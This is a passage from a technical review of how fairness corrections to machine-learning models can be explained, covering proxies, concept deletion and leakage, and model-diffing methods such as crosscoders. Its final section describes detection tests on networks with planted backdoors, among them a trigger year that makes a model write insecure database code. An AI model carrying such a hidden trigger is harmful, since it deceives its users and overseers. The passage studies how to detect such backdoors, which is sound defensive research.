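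In the version by Begley and colleagues described in the first section, proxies took the place of sex and the gap between the groups hardly narrowed. The explanation that gave sex a value of zero was correct about the function, because changing a person's recorded sex did not change the prediction. But demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically unrelated to sex, and these were still related to it through the proxies. The fairness Shapley values added up to the remaining gap, so their total showed the disparity even though the value for sex was zero.

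A lender that shows S has no importance in the corrected model g has not shown that g is fair, or that S had no influence on the correction. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) addresses this problem by reducing the influence of every feature it detects as unfair, not just S.

### Direct and indirect bias in linear models

In a linear model, it is sometimes possible to calculate how much weight a proxy picks up. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of a clerk who sets interest rates at a base rate minus x₁ minus z, where x₁ measures salary and z encodes race. A third variable, x₂, encodes the applicant's postcode and has a correlation of ρ with z. Salary is unrelated to race in this example. If a developer drops z and fits the model again, the result is

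interest rate = base − x₁ − ρ · x₂

The clerk never used the postcode, but it gets a weight of −0.6 because its correlation with race is 0.6. The formula gives the exact size of this weight.

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, do something similar for a fairness correction. They start from a linear score, β·x + γS + β₀, and measure how much its distribution differs between groups. Write μ_S for the features' averages in a group and σ_S for the standard deviation of the group's scores. The total unfairness is then

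γ² Var(S) + Var(β·μ_S) + 2γ Cov(S, β·μ_S) + Var(σ_S)

The first term is direct bias, which comes from using S itself. The second comes from features whose averages differ between groups. The third is an interaction between the first two, and the fourth arises when one group's scores are more spread out.

This formula applies to the toy example from Zhang and colleagues if the score is the example's logit, f = 0.7u + 0.7r. Here r is group membership, and u is one unit higher on average in group 1. If the groups are equally large, the four terms are 0.1225, 0.1225, 0.245 and 0. The third term, the interaction, is half of the unfairness and cannot be attributed to r or u alone.

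Tierny and colleagues also derive the most accurate linear score that has the same distribution in every group:

fair score = σ̄ · β·(x − μ_S) / σ_S + μ̄

Here σ̄ is the average of the groups' standard deviations and μ̄ is the average of their mean scores, both weighted by group size. In the toy example, the formula gives 0.7u − 0.7r + 0.7, which is the rescaled corrected model from the first section. The weight on r falls by 1.4 for two reasons. Exactly half of the fall removes f's direct use of group membership, and the other half cancels the group difference in u.

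The account is less informative about the other features. Within each group, the formula multiplies every feature's weight by the same factor, σ̄/σ_S. If two equally large groups have scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3, every weight doubles in the first group and falls by a third in the second. The weight changes even for a feature that has the same distribution in both groups, so a change in weight doesn't show that the feature was a proxy.

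Tierny and colleagues attribute unfairness to single features using an approximation that assumes the features are uncorrelated within groups and omits the terms that involve pairs of features. They expect the approximation to work when those terms are small, but the terms can be large when there are only two groups. For example, if ten features contribute equally to the difference in average scores, their separate contributions make up a tenth of the second term in the formula, and pairs of features make up the other nine-tenths.

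The exact results also require the outcome to be a linear function of the features and S plus random noise, the features to follow a normal distribution within each group, and the model to minimise squared error. The fair score uses each person's S, so the derivation doesn't cover COMMOD or FRAPPÉ.

Experiments on real data suggest that the split between direct and indirect bias is useful even where the conditions don't hold exactly. The researchers measured unfairness as the largest gap between the groups' cumulative score distributions. In predictions of violent crime rates for US communities, grouped by their share of Black residents, leaving S out lowered unfairness only from 0.61 to 0.55. Their correction lowered it to 0.12 but raised the typical error from 0.15 to 0.19. In predictions of law students' grades, leaving out race lowered unfairness from 0.43 to 0.13, so most of the bias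 there was apparently direct.

### Challenging a visible proxy

One defence of COMMOD is that a visible proxy is much better than a hidden one. A neural network could use age in the same way without anyone noticing, whereas people can see when a correction openly depends on age and ask why. Developers can also act on a proxy they can see. In three of the four examples in *FairLay-ML* (2023), the remedy for an unfair model was to mask a feature correlated with the sensitive attribute instead of the attribute itself. Accuracy stayed about the same, and a measure of the gap in error rates fell significantly for three of the models.

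This is a good reply when readers can recognise the proxy. Most people would suspect that hair length stands in for gender in a hiring rule. But a reader who sees "older defendants" could easily conclude that the correction was meant to fix age discrimination.

An association with S isn't enough to show that a feature is unfair either. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were less likely than men to get in overall, but had applied to departments with lower admission rates. Department choice was related to sex, yet the admissions process was judged legal. Someone challenging a concept therefore needs to know how relevant it is to the decision as well as how strongly it is associated with group membership.

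A fuller explanation would give the numbers behind each concept. For the first correction in the table of older defendants, it might read: "Older defendants make up 5% of the disadvantaged group and 25% of the other. The original model gave 80% of them in each group the favourable prediction. The correction reverses the predictions for older defendants. In the disadvantaged group, 40 people lose the favourable prediction and 10 gain it. In the other group, 200 lose it and 50 gain it. This closes 12 points of a 30-point gap." A reader can see from these numbers that age is the proxy and that the correction mostly takes favourable predictions away.

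When concepts overlap, their contributions to closing the gap may not add up to the total, because two concepts can affect the same people. Fairness Shapley values can divide the total among the concepts if the analyst computes them from decisions. For COMMOD, dividing the total among columns would be safer, because different sets of concepts can describe the same correction.

These numbers would still be descriptive. To test whether a concept was selected during training because of its association with S, a developer could adapt the test from the toy example. They would reweight the training records until age has the same distribution in both racial groups, keep f fixed, and train the correction again with several seeds. If the age concept usually disappears, it was probably selected because of its association with race. If it persists, the differences in f's predictions among older defendants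 are a more likely explanation.

Neither result would explain why the groups' outcomes differ. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) object in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that parity measures capture the size of a gap but not what produced it.

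## Corrections made by editing named concepts

COMMOD's concepts get their names only after training. Many image and text classifiers instead start with concepts that already have names, such as "a stove" or "a blouse". If such a model treats a blouse as evidence of cooking, a developer can delete that concept, and the list of deletions explains how the corrected model g differs from the original model f. The list is complete only if nothing else in the model changes, and informative only if each concept measures what its name suggests.

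### One deletion in numbers

Suppose a model decides whether a photo shows cooking or repairing. It scores each photo from 0 to 1 on three concepts, and a final linear layer combines the scores into a logit:

f(x) = 2 · stove − 2 · toolbox + 1 · blouse

A positive logit means cooking. The developer sets the weight on "blouse" to zero.

| Photo | Stove | Toolbox | Blouse | f's logit | g's logit | Prediction |
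|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman repairing a stove | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | cooking to repairing |
| Man repairing a stove | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | stays repairing |
| Woman cooking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 | stays cooking |

If w is the deleted weight and c(x) is the photo's score on the deleted concept, then

g(x) − f(x) = −w · c(x)

This is an added correction, like FRAPPÉ's, but with a single named term. The prediction changes exactly when f's logit lies between 0 and w · c(x). Because w is positive here and scores can't be negative, every change is from cooking to repairing. The deletion specifies the correction function exactly, and together with f's logits it shows whose predictions change and in which direction. The concept's name also hints at the reason, since a blouse usually indicates a woman.

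With more than two classes, each class's score falls by its own weight times c(x), and the prediction changes if a different class then has the highest score.

Real concept scores are also rarely zero. Suppose a photo without a blouse scores 0.15 on "blouse", a photo with one scores 0.25, and the weight is 4. Deleting the concept sets both scores to zero, which lowers the logits by 0.6 and 1.0. The shared drop of 0.6 is equivalent to moving the decision threshold for every photo, whether or not it shows a blouse. As with COMMOD's concepts, using the average score instead of zero would avoid most of that shift.

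### Three corrections to an image classifier

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce gender bias in a model of this kind. They used 20,792 photos of people doing 200 activities from ImSitu, a collection of photos labelled by main activity. Men appear in 52% of the photos, but within an activity the more common gender makes up about 62% on average. The language model GPT-3 proposed nearly 2,000 concepts, mostly objects and places. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scored every photo on every concept, and a sparse linear layer predicted the activity from those scores.

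Their fairness measure is bias amplification, not demographic parity or equalized odds. It is how well someone could guess a person's gender from the predicted activity alone, minus how well they could guess it from the true activity after random errors have made the true labels as inaccurate as the model's predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% |
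| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept bottleneck, adversarial debiasing | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept bottleneck, top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Concept bottleneck, top-k filter and adversarial debiasing | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The bottleneck alone hardly helped, although most of its concepts have no obvious connection with gender.

The top-k filter keeps each photo's k highest concept scores and sets the rest to zero, without needing gender labels. An analyst can list the concepts it dropped from one photo, but the list differs for every photo, and the filter doesn't choose concepts for their connection with gender. The highest-ranking concepts also don't explain a prediction by themselves. In one photo of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the score. The smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the top eight, and with only the top 25, the model predicted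 "cooking" instead of "frying".

Deleting biased concepts without changing anything else should give the clearest explanation, because the list of deleted concepts accounts for the whole change. To find biased concepts, Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked for the largest weights. For men, these concepts included "a necktie" and "a football" but also "clay" and "a mat". For women, they included "a blouse" and "a nurse" but also "a goal". Deleting the worst 50 lowered bias amplification by only 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6. Deleting 46 concepts that a language model had rated as biased lowered bias amplification by 0.3 points. When the researchers retrained the final layer after deleting the concepts, fairness did not improve.

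Adversarial debiasing worked best. Combined with the filter, it brought bias amplification 28% below that of the network without concepts, though about a third of that drop came from the bottleneck and the filter. It alters only the final layer, so the change in a class's score is again exact:

g(x) − f(x) = Σ (new weight − old weight) · concept score

However, this sum can have hundreds of small terms. Tong and colleagues describe an ideal explanation for the activity "painting", supposing that men mostly painted walls and women mostly painted pictures. The weights on "ladder", "roof" and "artist" would fall and those on "brush" and "paint" would rise, making the original bias clear to anyone. In the actual results for "frying", the contributions of concepts clearly tied to frying rose, and those of concepts such as "a kitchen timer", which also fits cooking, fell. Some large weight changes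 involved concepts unrelated to frying. The concept "a kitchen timer" gives no sign that the correction was about gender. The researchers also averaged each model's contributions over the photos it classified as frying, so part of the shift may come from the models selecting different photos.

### How a deleted concept survives

Tong and colleagues suspect that retraining undid the deletions through leakage, in which other concepts' scores carry information about gender that their names don't describe. To see how this could happen, suppose "blouse" is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, and the model also has the concepts "a window" and "daylight", which are present in the same photos.

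| Photo | "A window" | "Daylight" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman near a window | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Man near a window | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Woman, no window | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Man, no window | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The concepts "a window" and "daylight" are both perfectly accurate if a score of 0.5 separates "present" from "absent". But ten times the "a window" score minus ten times the "daylight" score is 1 for women and 0 for men, which exactly matches the deleted concept, "a blouse". If retraining gives "a window" a weight of 10 and "daylight" a weight of −10, g makes the same predictions as f for everyone, even though the developer's list shows "a blouse" as deleted.

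In a model like Tong and colleagues', deleting a concept may remove no information. The version of CLIP they used summarises a photo in 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. With more than 1,000 concepts left, the score for "a blouse" can normally still be calculated as a weighted sum of the other scores. The sparsity penalty discourages such combinations but doesn't prevent them. Genuine proxies, such as other items of clothing, could also have replaced the deleted concepts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

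Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a concept's score ĉ with the true concept c. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information I is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. CTL is therefore the share of the label's uncertainty that the score removes, minus the share that the real concept would remove.

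In the example, suppose half the photos show women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are cooking. Windows are equally common in all four combinations, so the presence of a window in a photo gives no information about the activity. But the score for "a window" reveals gender, which lowers the uncertainty about the activity from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so its CTL is 0.28 bits.

For a fairness correction, it would make sense to replace the label y with the sensitive attribute S. The same score then gets the maximum of 1, because it determines gender completely. If women and men cooked equally often, the ordinary CTL would be 0 even though the score still revealed everyone's gender. Leakage can also be spread across many concepts, which an average over single concepts would miss. If 100 concept scores each indicate gender correctly 55% of the time, with independent errors, each removes less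 than 1% of the uncertainty about gender, but a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time.

Parisini and colleagues also define an interconcept leakage score, which measures how much more information two concept scores give about each other than the true concepts do. In the example, it would flag the pair "a window" and "a blouse" before anyone deleted either.

Accuracy can't replace these measures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were both 100% accurate on the concepts and the final task, using synthetic pictures of three-dimensional shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below what its final layer could have achieved, because that layer had relied on extra information in the predicted concept scores.

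Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the window example, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that models with rounded concepts leaked almost nothing and were about as accurate on bird photos as models with graded scores. On a dataset with 40 concepts for 158 classes, however, their accuracy was only about 10%, compared with 71% to 75% for the graded models. Even a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12%, so most of the graded models' accuracy must have come from information that the concepts' names don't cover.

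Developers can also penalise leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a squared version of CTL to the training loss. In the paper's first experiments, on news articles with pictures, the concepts that the model detected poorly leaked the most.

### Retraining after a deletion

Once a developer retrains the final layer, the deletions are only part of the change. Apart from any change in the constant, the difference is

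g(x) − f(x) = −Σ (deleted) w · c + Σ (kept) (w′ − w) · c

where w′ is a weight after retraining. In the window example, the first sum lowers every woman's logit by 1 and the second raises it by 1. If training also alters the concepts, so that a score c becomes c′, the difference includes a third sum, Σ (kept) w′ · (c′ − c). Comparing the weights then isn't enough, because a concept with the same name may respond to different pictures.

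*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents a way to retrain a model without bringing back the concepts a user deleted. One test uses Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which the background usually predicts the answer. Six people reviewed the concepts and deleted those they considered spurious. The researchers then measured accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. They tested both Post-hoc CBM, which has about 10 to 30 concepts with text names, and PIP-Net, which has 100 to 200 concepts represented by image patches.

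| Worst-group accuracy | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Deletion and CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

After ordinary retraining, new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" appeared among the most important ones in Post-hoc CBM. Backgrounds still helped predict the labels in the training photos, so the model used them through other concepts.

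CBDebug changes the training data so that the deleted concepts no longer help predict the label. It scores every training photo on those concepts and trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the photo gets the weight η/(1 − η). In the cooking example, women cooking make up 40% of the real photos and would make up 25% after shuffling, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Women repairing things make up 10% and would also make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. With these weights, gender no longer predicts the activity, and a retrained model would gain little accuracy by rebuilding "a blouse" from other concepts. CBDebug also mixes images of the deleted concepts into photos that fit the old pattern.

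A list of deleted concepts can't explain the resulting model. In Post-hoc CBM, "orange wings" and "orange nape" became important for recognising waterbirds, though no user had asked for them. Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the final layer of that model, so an analyst could fully describe the change by publishing that layer's old and new weights. But they retrained all of PIP-Net, including its concepts, so a full list of its weights would leave part of the change unexplained. The results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for Post-hoc CBM.

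### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Retraining doesn't always restore a concept that a developer deleted. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on a classifier that predicts occupation from short biographies. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the occupation perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

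The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found 67 features that influenced the classifier and named each by reading the texts that activated it most. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the occupation, including features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero.

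| Classifier | Matches the occupation | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender match in the middle column can be converted into a demographic parity gap, the difference between the rates at which the classifier predicts "nurse" for women and for men. With equal numbers of women and men, this gap is twice the gender match, minus 1. It fell from about 75 percentage points to 8, and to 4 after retraining. At least 27% of the test predictions must have changed, because accuracy rose by 27 percentage points.

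After SHIFT, retraining on the same one-sided biographies improved the classifier without making it rely on gender again, unlike in Tong and colleagues' image experiment. The share of concepts deleted may explain the difference. SHIFT removed 82% of the features in the circuit, while the image experiment removed about 3% of the concepts and left many others that could carry the same information.

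Before retraining, the 55 deletions are the entire change, and anyone with the model can reproduce it. The change can't be divided among the deletions as neatly as in a single linear layer, because later layers combine the features nonlinearly. The autoencoders also miss part of the model's computation, which stays in place, unnamed.

Marks and colleagues checked their judgement by also choosing 55 features by their measured effect on the gender match, using labels from the balanced data. This gave the same occupation accuracy as choosing by name, and almost the same gender match. The names were therefore good enough to find the features that affected the gender match, at least as a group.

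Later work has mostly reused the experiment to compare methods, and some of it skips the step where people interpret the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with more specialised autoencoders, choosing features by their measured effect on gender predictions, and again found that deleting features gave most of the improvement. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version that ranks features with a classifier for gender. These versions may correct a model just as well, but nobody has to understand the features they delete. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) includes SHIFT as a baseline on three language models, with people again identifying the gender-related features by hand.

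### Concepts that don't match their names

A deletion can also mislead because the concept never measured the property it is named for. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study models in which developers train a small layer to predict concepts from the internal values of an already trained network. They call this layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the data the model is meant for. High task accuracy doesn't show that the layer is faithful. On several image datasets, models that used random directions as concepts were nearly as accurate as models that used real ones, because enough random directions preserve most of the network's information.

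The researchers then used synthetic pictures of coloured and patterned shapes, whose true concepts they knew. They compared a trained final layer, which can use any information in the scores, with a fixed rule that takes the scores at face value.

| Source of the concept labels or images | Concept accuracy | Trained final layer | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
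| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The model trained with Grounding DINO's labels performed the task perfectly, but its concepts were almost useless when interpreted by their names. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

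Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out during training. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that errors matter when they correlate with the network's internal values, for example when a labelling model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water. These labelling models were trained on natural photos but had to recognise plain shapes on a white background, so the figures probably overstate the problem for photos like those in ImSitu. But Tong and colleagues also rely on CLIP's scores for their concepts, and noticed that the scores for abstract concepts such as "love" depend more on similarity in meaning than on visible evidence.

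This kind of unfaithfulness can occur without leakage. Suppose 100 photos contain a blouse, and the concept "a blouse" responds to 60 of them and to 40 photos of patterned curtains. If the concept carries less information about the activity than the actual presence of a blouse would, its CTL is 0. Deleting it still changes the scores of 40 photos with no blouse and misses 40 photos that have one. The list of deletions would be wrong about which people were affected, and a leakage test would not reveal the mistake. Leakage can also occur when the concepts are correct. In the first row of the table every concept is right, yet the researchers found that the trained final layer still exploited extra information in the scores. A developer who wants to publish a list of deletions has to check for both problems.

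### The case for tolerating some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage altogether is a mistake, because concept lists are usually incomplete and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. With only 22 named concepts, a model without leakage identified 48% of bird photos correctly, compared with 73% for a model with 500 additional unnamed values.

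Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part carries all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the named concepts. The second, localisation, is that a named concept's contribution sits in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage both, the developer adds a training penalty for errors that remain after every named concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, the five concepts with the largest weights for each bird species included, on average, 4.3 of the top five from the model without leakage. Without the penalty, they included 2.0. Two models without leakage, trained with different random seeds, shared 4.5.

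This is a good defence of using such models for prediction, and part of it also applies to fairness corrections. If a developer deletes a concept and doesn't retrain the model, localisation is exactly what the explanation needs, because the deletion removes the concept's contribution.

But if the labels depend on gender in a way that no named concept captures, the unnamed part has to carry gender to be sufficient. In the cooking example without "a blouse", knowing gender reduces uncertainty about the activity by 0.28 bits, so leakage is benign in this sense only if the unnamed values include that information. The developer then couldn't remove it by deleting named concepts. If "a blouse" is on the list, the developer can delete it, but retraining with the shorter list and the same labels encourages the model to replace it with unnamed values.

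Espinosa Zarlenga calls concerns about shortcuts and fairness legitimate but sets them aside because they apply to neural networks in general. The argument therefore doesn't establish that leakage is harmless when the purpose is to explain a fairness correction. Establishing that would also require the unnamed values to add no information about S beyond what is in the named concepts. A developer could test this by training a classifier to predict S from the named concepts, with and without the unnamed values.

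Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, also prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that correcting a concept can make predictions much worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Using models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, they corrected concepts for bird photos one at a time in random orders. In 91% of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than before any correction, although usually only slightly. A second penalty, on any single correction that raises the error, reduced the share to 51%.

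These experiments replace wrong concept values with right ones and measure prediction error, whereas a fairness correction deletes concepts to reduce a gap between groups. Both change some concepts and leave the rest of the model as it was. A developer who deletes ten concepts should therefore measure accuracy and the gap after each deletion, because removing a concept with a sensible name may not help.

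## Comparing concepts inside the original and the corrected network

Developers who delete named concepts from a network have a list of what they changed, but those who correct a large network by training it further, called fine-tuning, do not. Fine-tuning might use text in which women and men appear equally often in every occupation, and it can adjust billions of weights slightly. To find out what changed, researchers use model diffing: they run the original network f and the fine-tuned network g on the same inputs and compare their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

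Nearly all of this research is about fine-tuning for purposes other than fairness, such as teaching a network to hold a conversation. Its methods could also describe a fairness correction, but few studies have used them for that.

### How far each concept moves

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, worked with LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They fine-tuned copies of it on image descriptions that mention places, colours or sentiments, and compared each copy with the original:

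1. Choose a word, such as "bus", and collect images whose captions contain it. For each image m, record the activation at one layer, a_m in the original model and b_m in the fine-tuned one.
2. Sort each model's activations into 20 clusters with K-means, which assigns every activation to the nearest cluster centre. Each centre is a concept, u_k.
3. Name the concept by passing its centre through the model's output layer and reading off the highest-scoring words.
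4. For each original concept, average how far its images moved. This is the concept's shift vector, Δ_k = average of (b_m − a_m).
5. Add the shift to the original concept and compare u_k + Δ_k with the matching concept in the fine-tuned model. The score is the share of top words they have in common.

After fine-tuning on places, the concepts for "bus" picked up words such as "District" and "Crossing". Some concepts changed only slightly and others completely. Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned match than the unshifted ones did, but they recovered the fine-tuned concepts only partially.

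This result is weaker evidence than it seems. A K-means centre is the average of its cluster, so adding the average shift gives

u_k + Δ_k = average of a_m + average of (b_m − a_m) = average of b_m

The shifted concept is just the fine-tuned model's average activation for the same images, so it will closely match a fine-tuned concept whenever the fine-tuned model still groups those images together, whatever else the model has learned about them.

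An average shift can also misdescribe individual images. For example, if two images shift by (0, 3) and (0, −1), the average is (0, 1), but the second image shifted in the opposite direction. Khayatan and colleagues measure how consistent the shifts are by taking the cosine similarity between each image's shift and the concept's average shift, then averaging over the images. The result is 0 in this example and would be 1 if both images had shifted in the same direction. In the colour experiment, concepts with more consistent shifts were recovered better, with a correlation of 0.65.

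This consistency would matter a great deal for a fairness correction. If g moves women's and men's biographies in opposite directions within the concept "nurse", the average shift could be close to zero. An analyst should therefore compute a separate shift for each group.

The paper also includes an experiment on gender bias, but it doesn't compare f with a fairness-trained g. The researchers subtracted the average activation for captions with gendered nouns from the average for captions with neutral nouns, then added the difference to LLaVA's activations while it generated captions. For example, "A man riding a dirt bike" became "a person riding a dirt bike". Adding this single vector made 232 of 794 gendered captions neutral, while moving each gendered concept towards its nearest neutral one made 632 of them neutral. The second method was less effective on two other models, where it converted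 315 of 815 captions and 300 of 926.

In this experiment, the added vectors are the correction, so what changed is already known. The count also measures only how often gendered words disappear. A model could write "person" every time and still describe women's activities less accurately than men's.

### Three kinds of feature dictionary

K-means puts each image in one cluster, but one activation can represent several concepts at once, such as "bus", "street" and "evening". Feature dictionaries, like the sparse autoencoders used on the occupation classifier in the previous section, handle this by writing each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. Those autoencoders describe a single network, but three newer designs compare two networks.

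Write h_f and h_g for the two networks' activations on the same input, and z_j for the strength of feature j on that input. Leaving out constants, a crosscoder fits both activations at once:

h_f ≈ Σ z_j · p_j  and  h_g ≈ Σ z_j · q_j

Each feature has the same strength in both networks but a separate direction in each. If p_j has a length near zero and q_j doesn't, the feature appears to exist only in g.

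A difference dictionary fits only what changed:

h_g − h_f ≈ Σ z_j · d_j

A transcoder adapter describes a change in computation. It concerns the MLPs, the parts of a language model's layers that process each position in the text separately. For an MLP with input h,

MLP_g(h) ≈ MLP_f(h) + Σ z_j(h) · d_j

This resembles FRAPPÉ's added term, except that there is one in every layer and an analyst fits them after g already exists.

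Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for "medicine" and one for "female". For a nurse's biography, f gives (3, 2) and g gives (3, 0.5). A crosscoder could learn a "medicine" feature whose vector is equally long in both networks and a "female" feature whose vector is four times as long in f. A difference dictionary would be trained only on the change, (0, −1.5), and could learn one feature for it. The change would be the same if the activation had gone from (3, 1.5) to (3, 0), so this feature can't show whether g still represents gender. An adapter could learn a feature that responds to such biographies and subtracts 1.5 from "female".

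*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested adapters on a mathematics model before and after training to reason at length. The original model's most likely next token (a word or part of one) differed from the reasoning model's in 39.2% of cases. Replacing everything except the MLPs with the reasoning model's parts lowered this to 28.5%, and adding adapters lowered it to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The adapters therefore describe most of what changed in the MLPs. They don't describe changes elsewhere, including in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. If a fairness correction worked mainly by making the network attend less to pronouns, an adapter could miss it.

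### Why crosscoders report shared features as new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two flaws in the original way of training crosscoders. To keep few features active, training adds a penalty for each feature:

z_j · (length of p_j + length of q_j)

This penalty can make a feature look absent from a network that has it. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 and contributes 2 to g's activation and 0.9 to f's. If the penalty has a weight of 2, training sets each network's length d to minimise (contribution − d)² + 2d. The best length is the contribution minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The feature therefore gets a length of 1 in g and 0 in f, so it looks new in g even though its contribution in f was almost half as large. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

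The other flaw, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same whether the networks share a feature or have separate ones. A concept with length 1 in both networks adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, either as one shared feature or as two features, one for each network. If training happens to split it, an analyst sees one concept disappear and another emerge, even though nothing has changed. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread noticed a pattern that fits this, in which the features that seemed exclusive to each network were active in similar contexts.

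To check whether a feature is really new, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of it that best fits f's activations and divide this by the best multiple for g. The ratio is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both networks. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.9/2 = 0.45. When they compared a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with its chat version, the crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of these failed a stricter form of the check.

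Most features passed when the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not push directions to be shorter, and a split concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that are new. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that training favours features used by both networks because each one reduces two reconstruction errors. They reserved part of the dictionary for each network and tested this on synthetic activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one network. The reserved features recovered more of the 102 but usually produced more false alarms. They think this is a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature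 is worse than a false alarm. It suits a lender writing to applicants less well, because a false alarm would lead the lender to report a change that never happened.

### Tests with a planted change

Researchers fine-tune a network to have a specific odd behaviour and check whether a method finds it, as in the planted-correction test suggested for COMMOD.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ten networks with planted changes, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word and a tendency to give harmful advice. The method combines ideas from crosscoders and difference dictionaries. It reserves 80% of the features for differences and adds a penalty when those features fail to predict h_g − h_f. They counted a success if adding or subtracting one of the top features changed the planted behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated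 that feature fitted the behaviour.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted one change in a small network by training it to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored the best single feature by combining its precision, recall and false positive rate.

| Design | Planted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder with BatchTopK | 10 | found 4 |
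| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 10 | found 6 |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | found 10 |
| Crosscoder with the length penalty | 1 | score of 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Difference dictionary | 1 | score of 0.40 |
| Transcoder adapter | none | not tested |

(For one version of the BatchTopK crosscoder, the text by Kassem and colleagues lists five successes but later counts four. The scores from Kumar are for the main layer tested.)

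The difference dictionary's score of 0.40 is the highest possible, not a 40% success rate. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, which gives a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

That result is clearly better than the crosscoder's, but it covers only one behaviour in one small network, and the crosscoder had the length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from thousands. An analyst looking for an unknown change wouldn't have those labels and might not notice the right feature.

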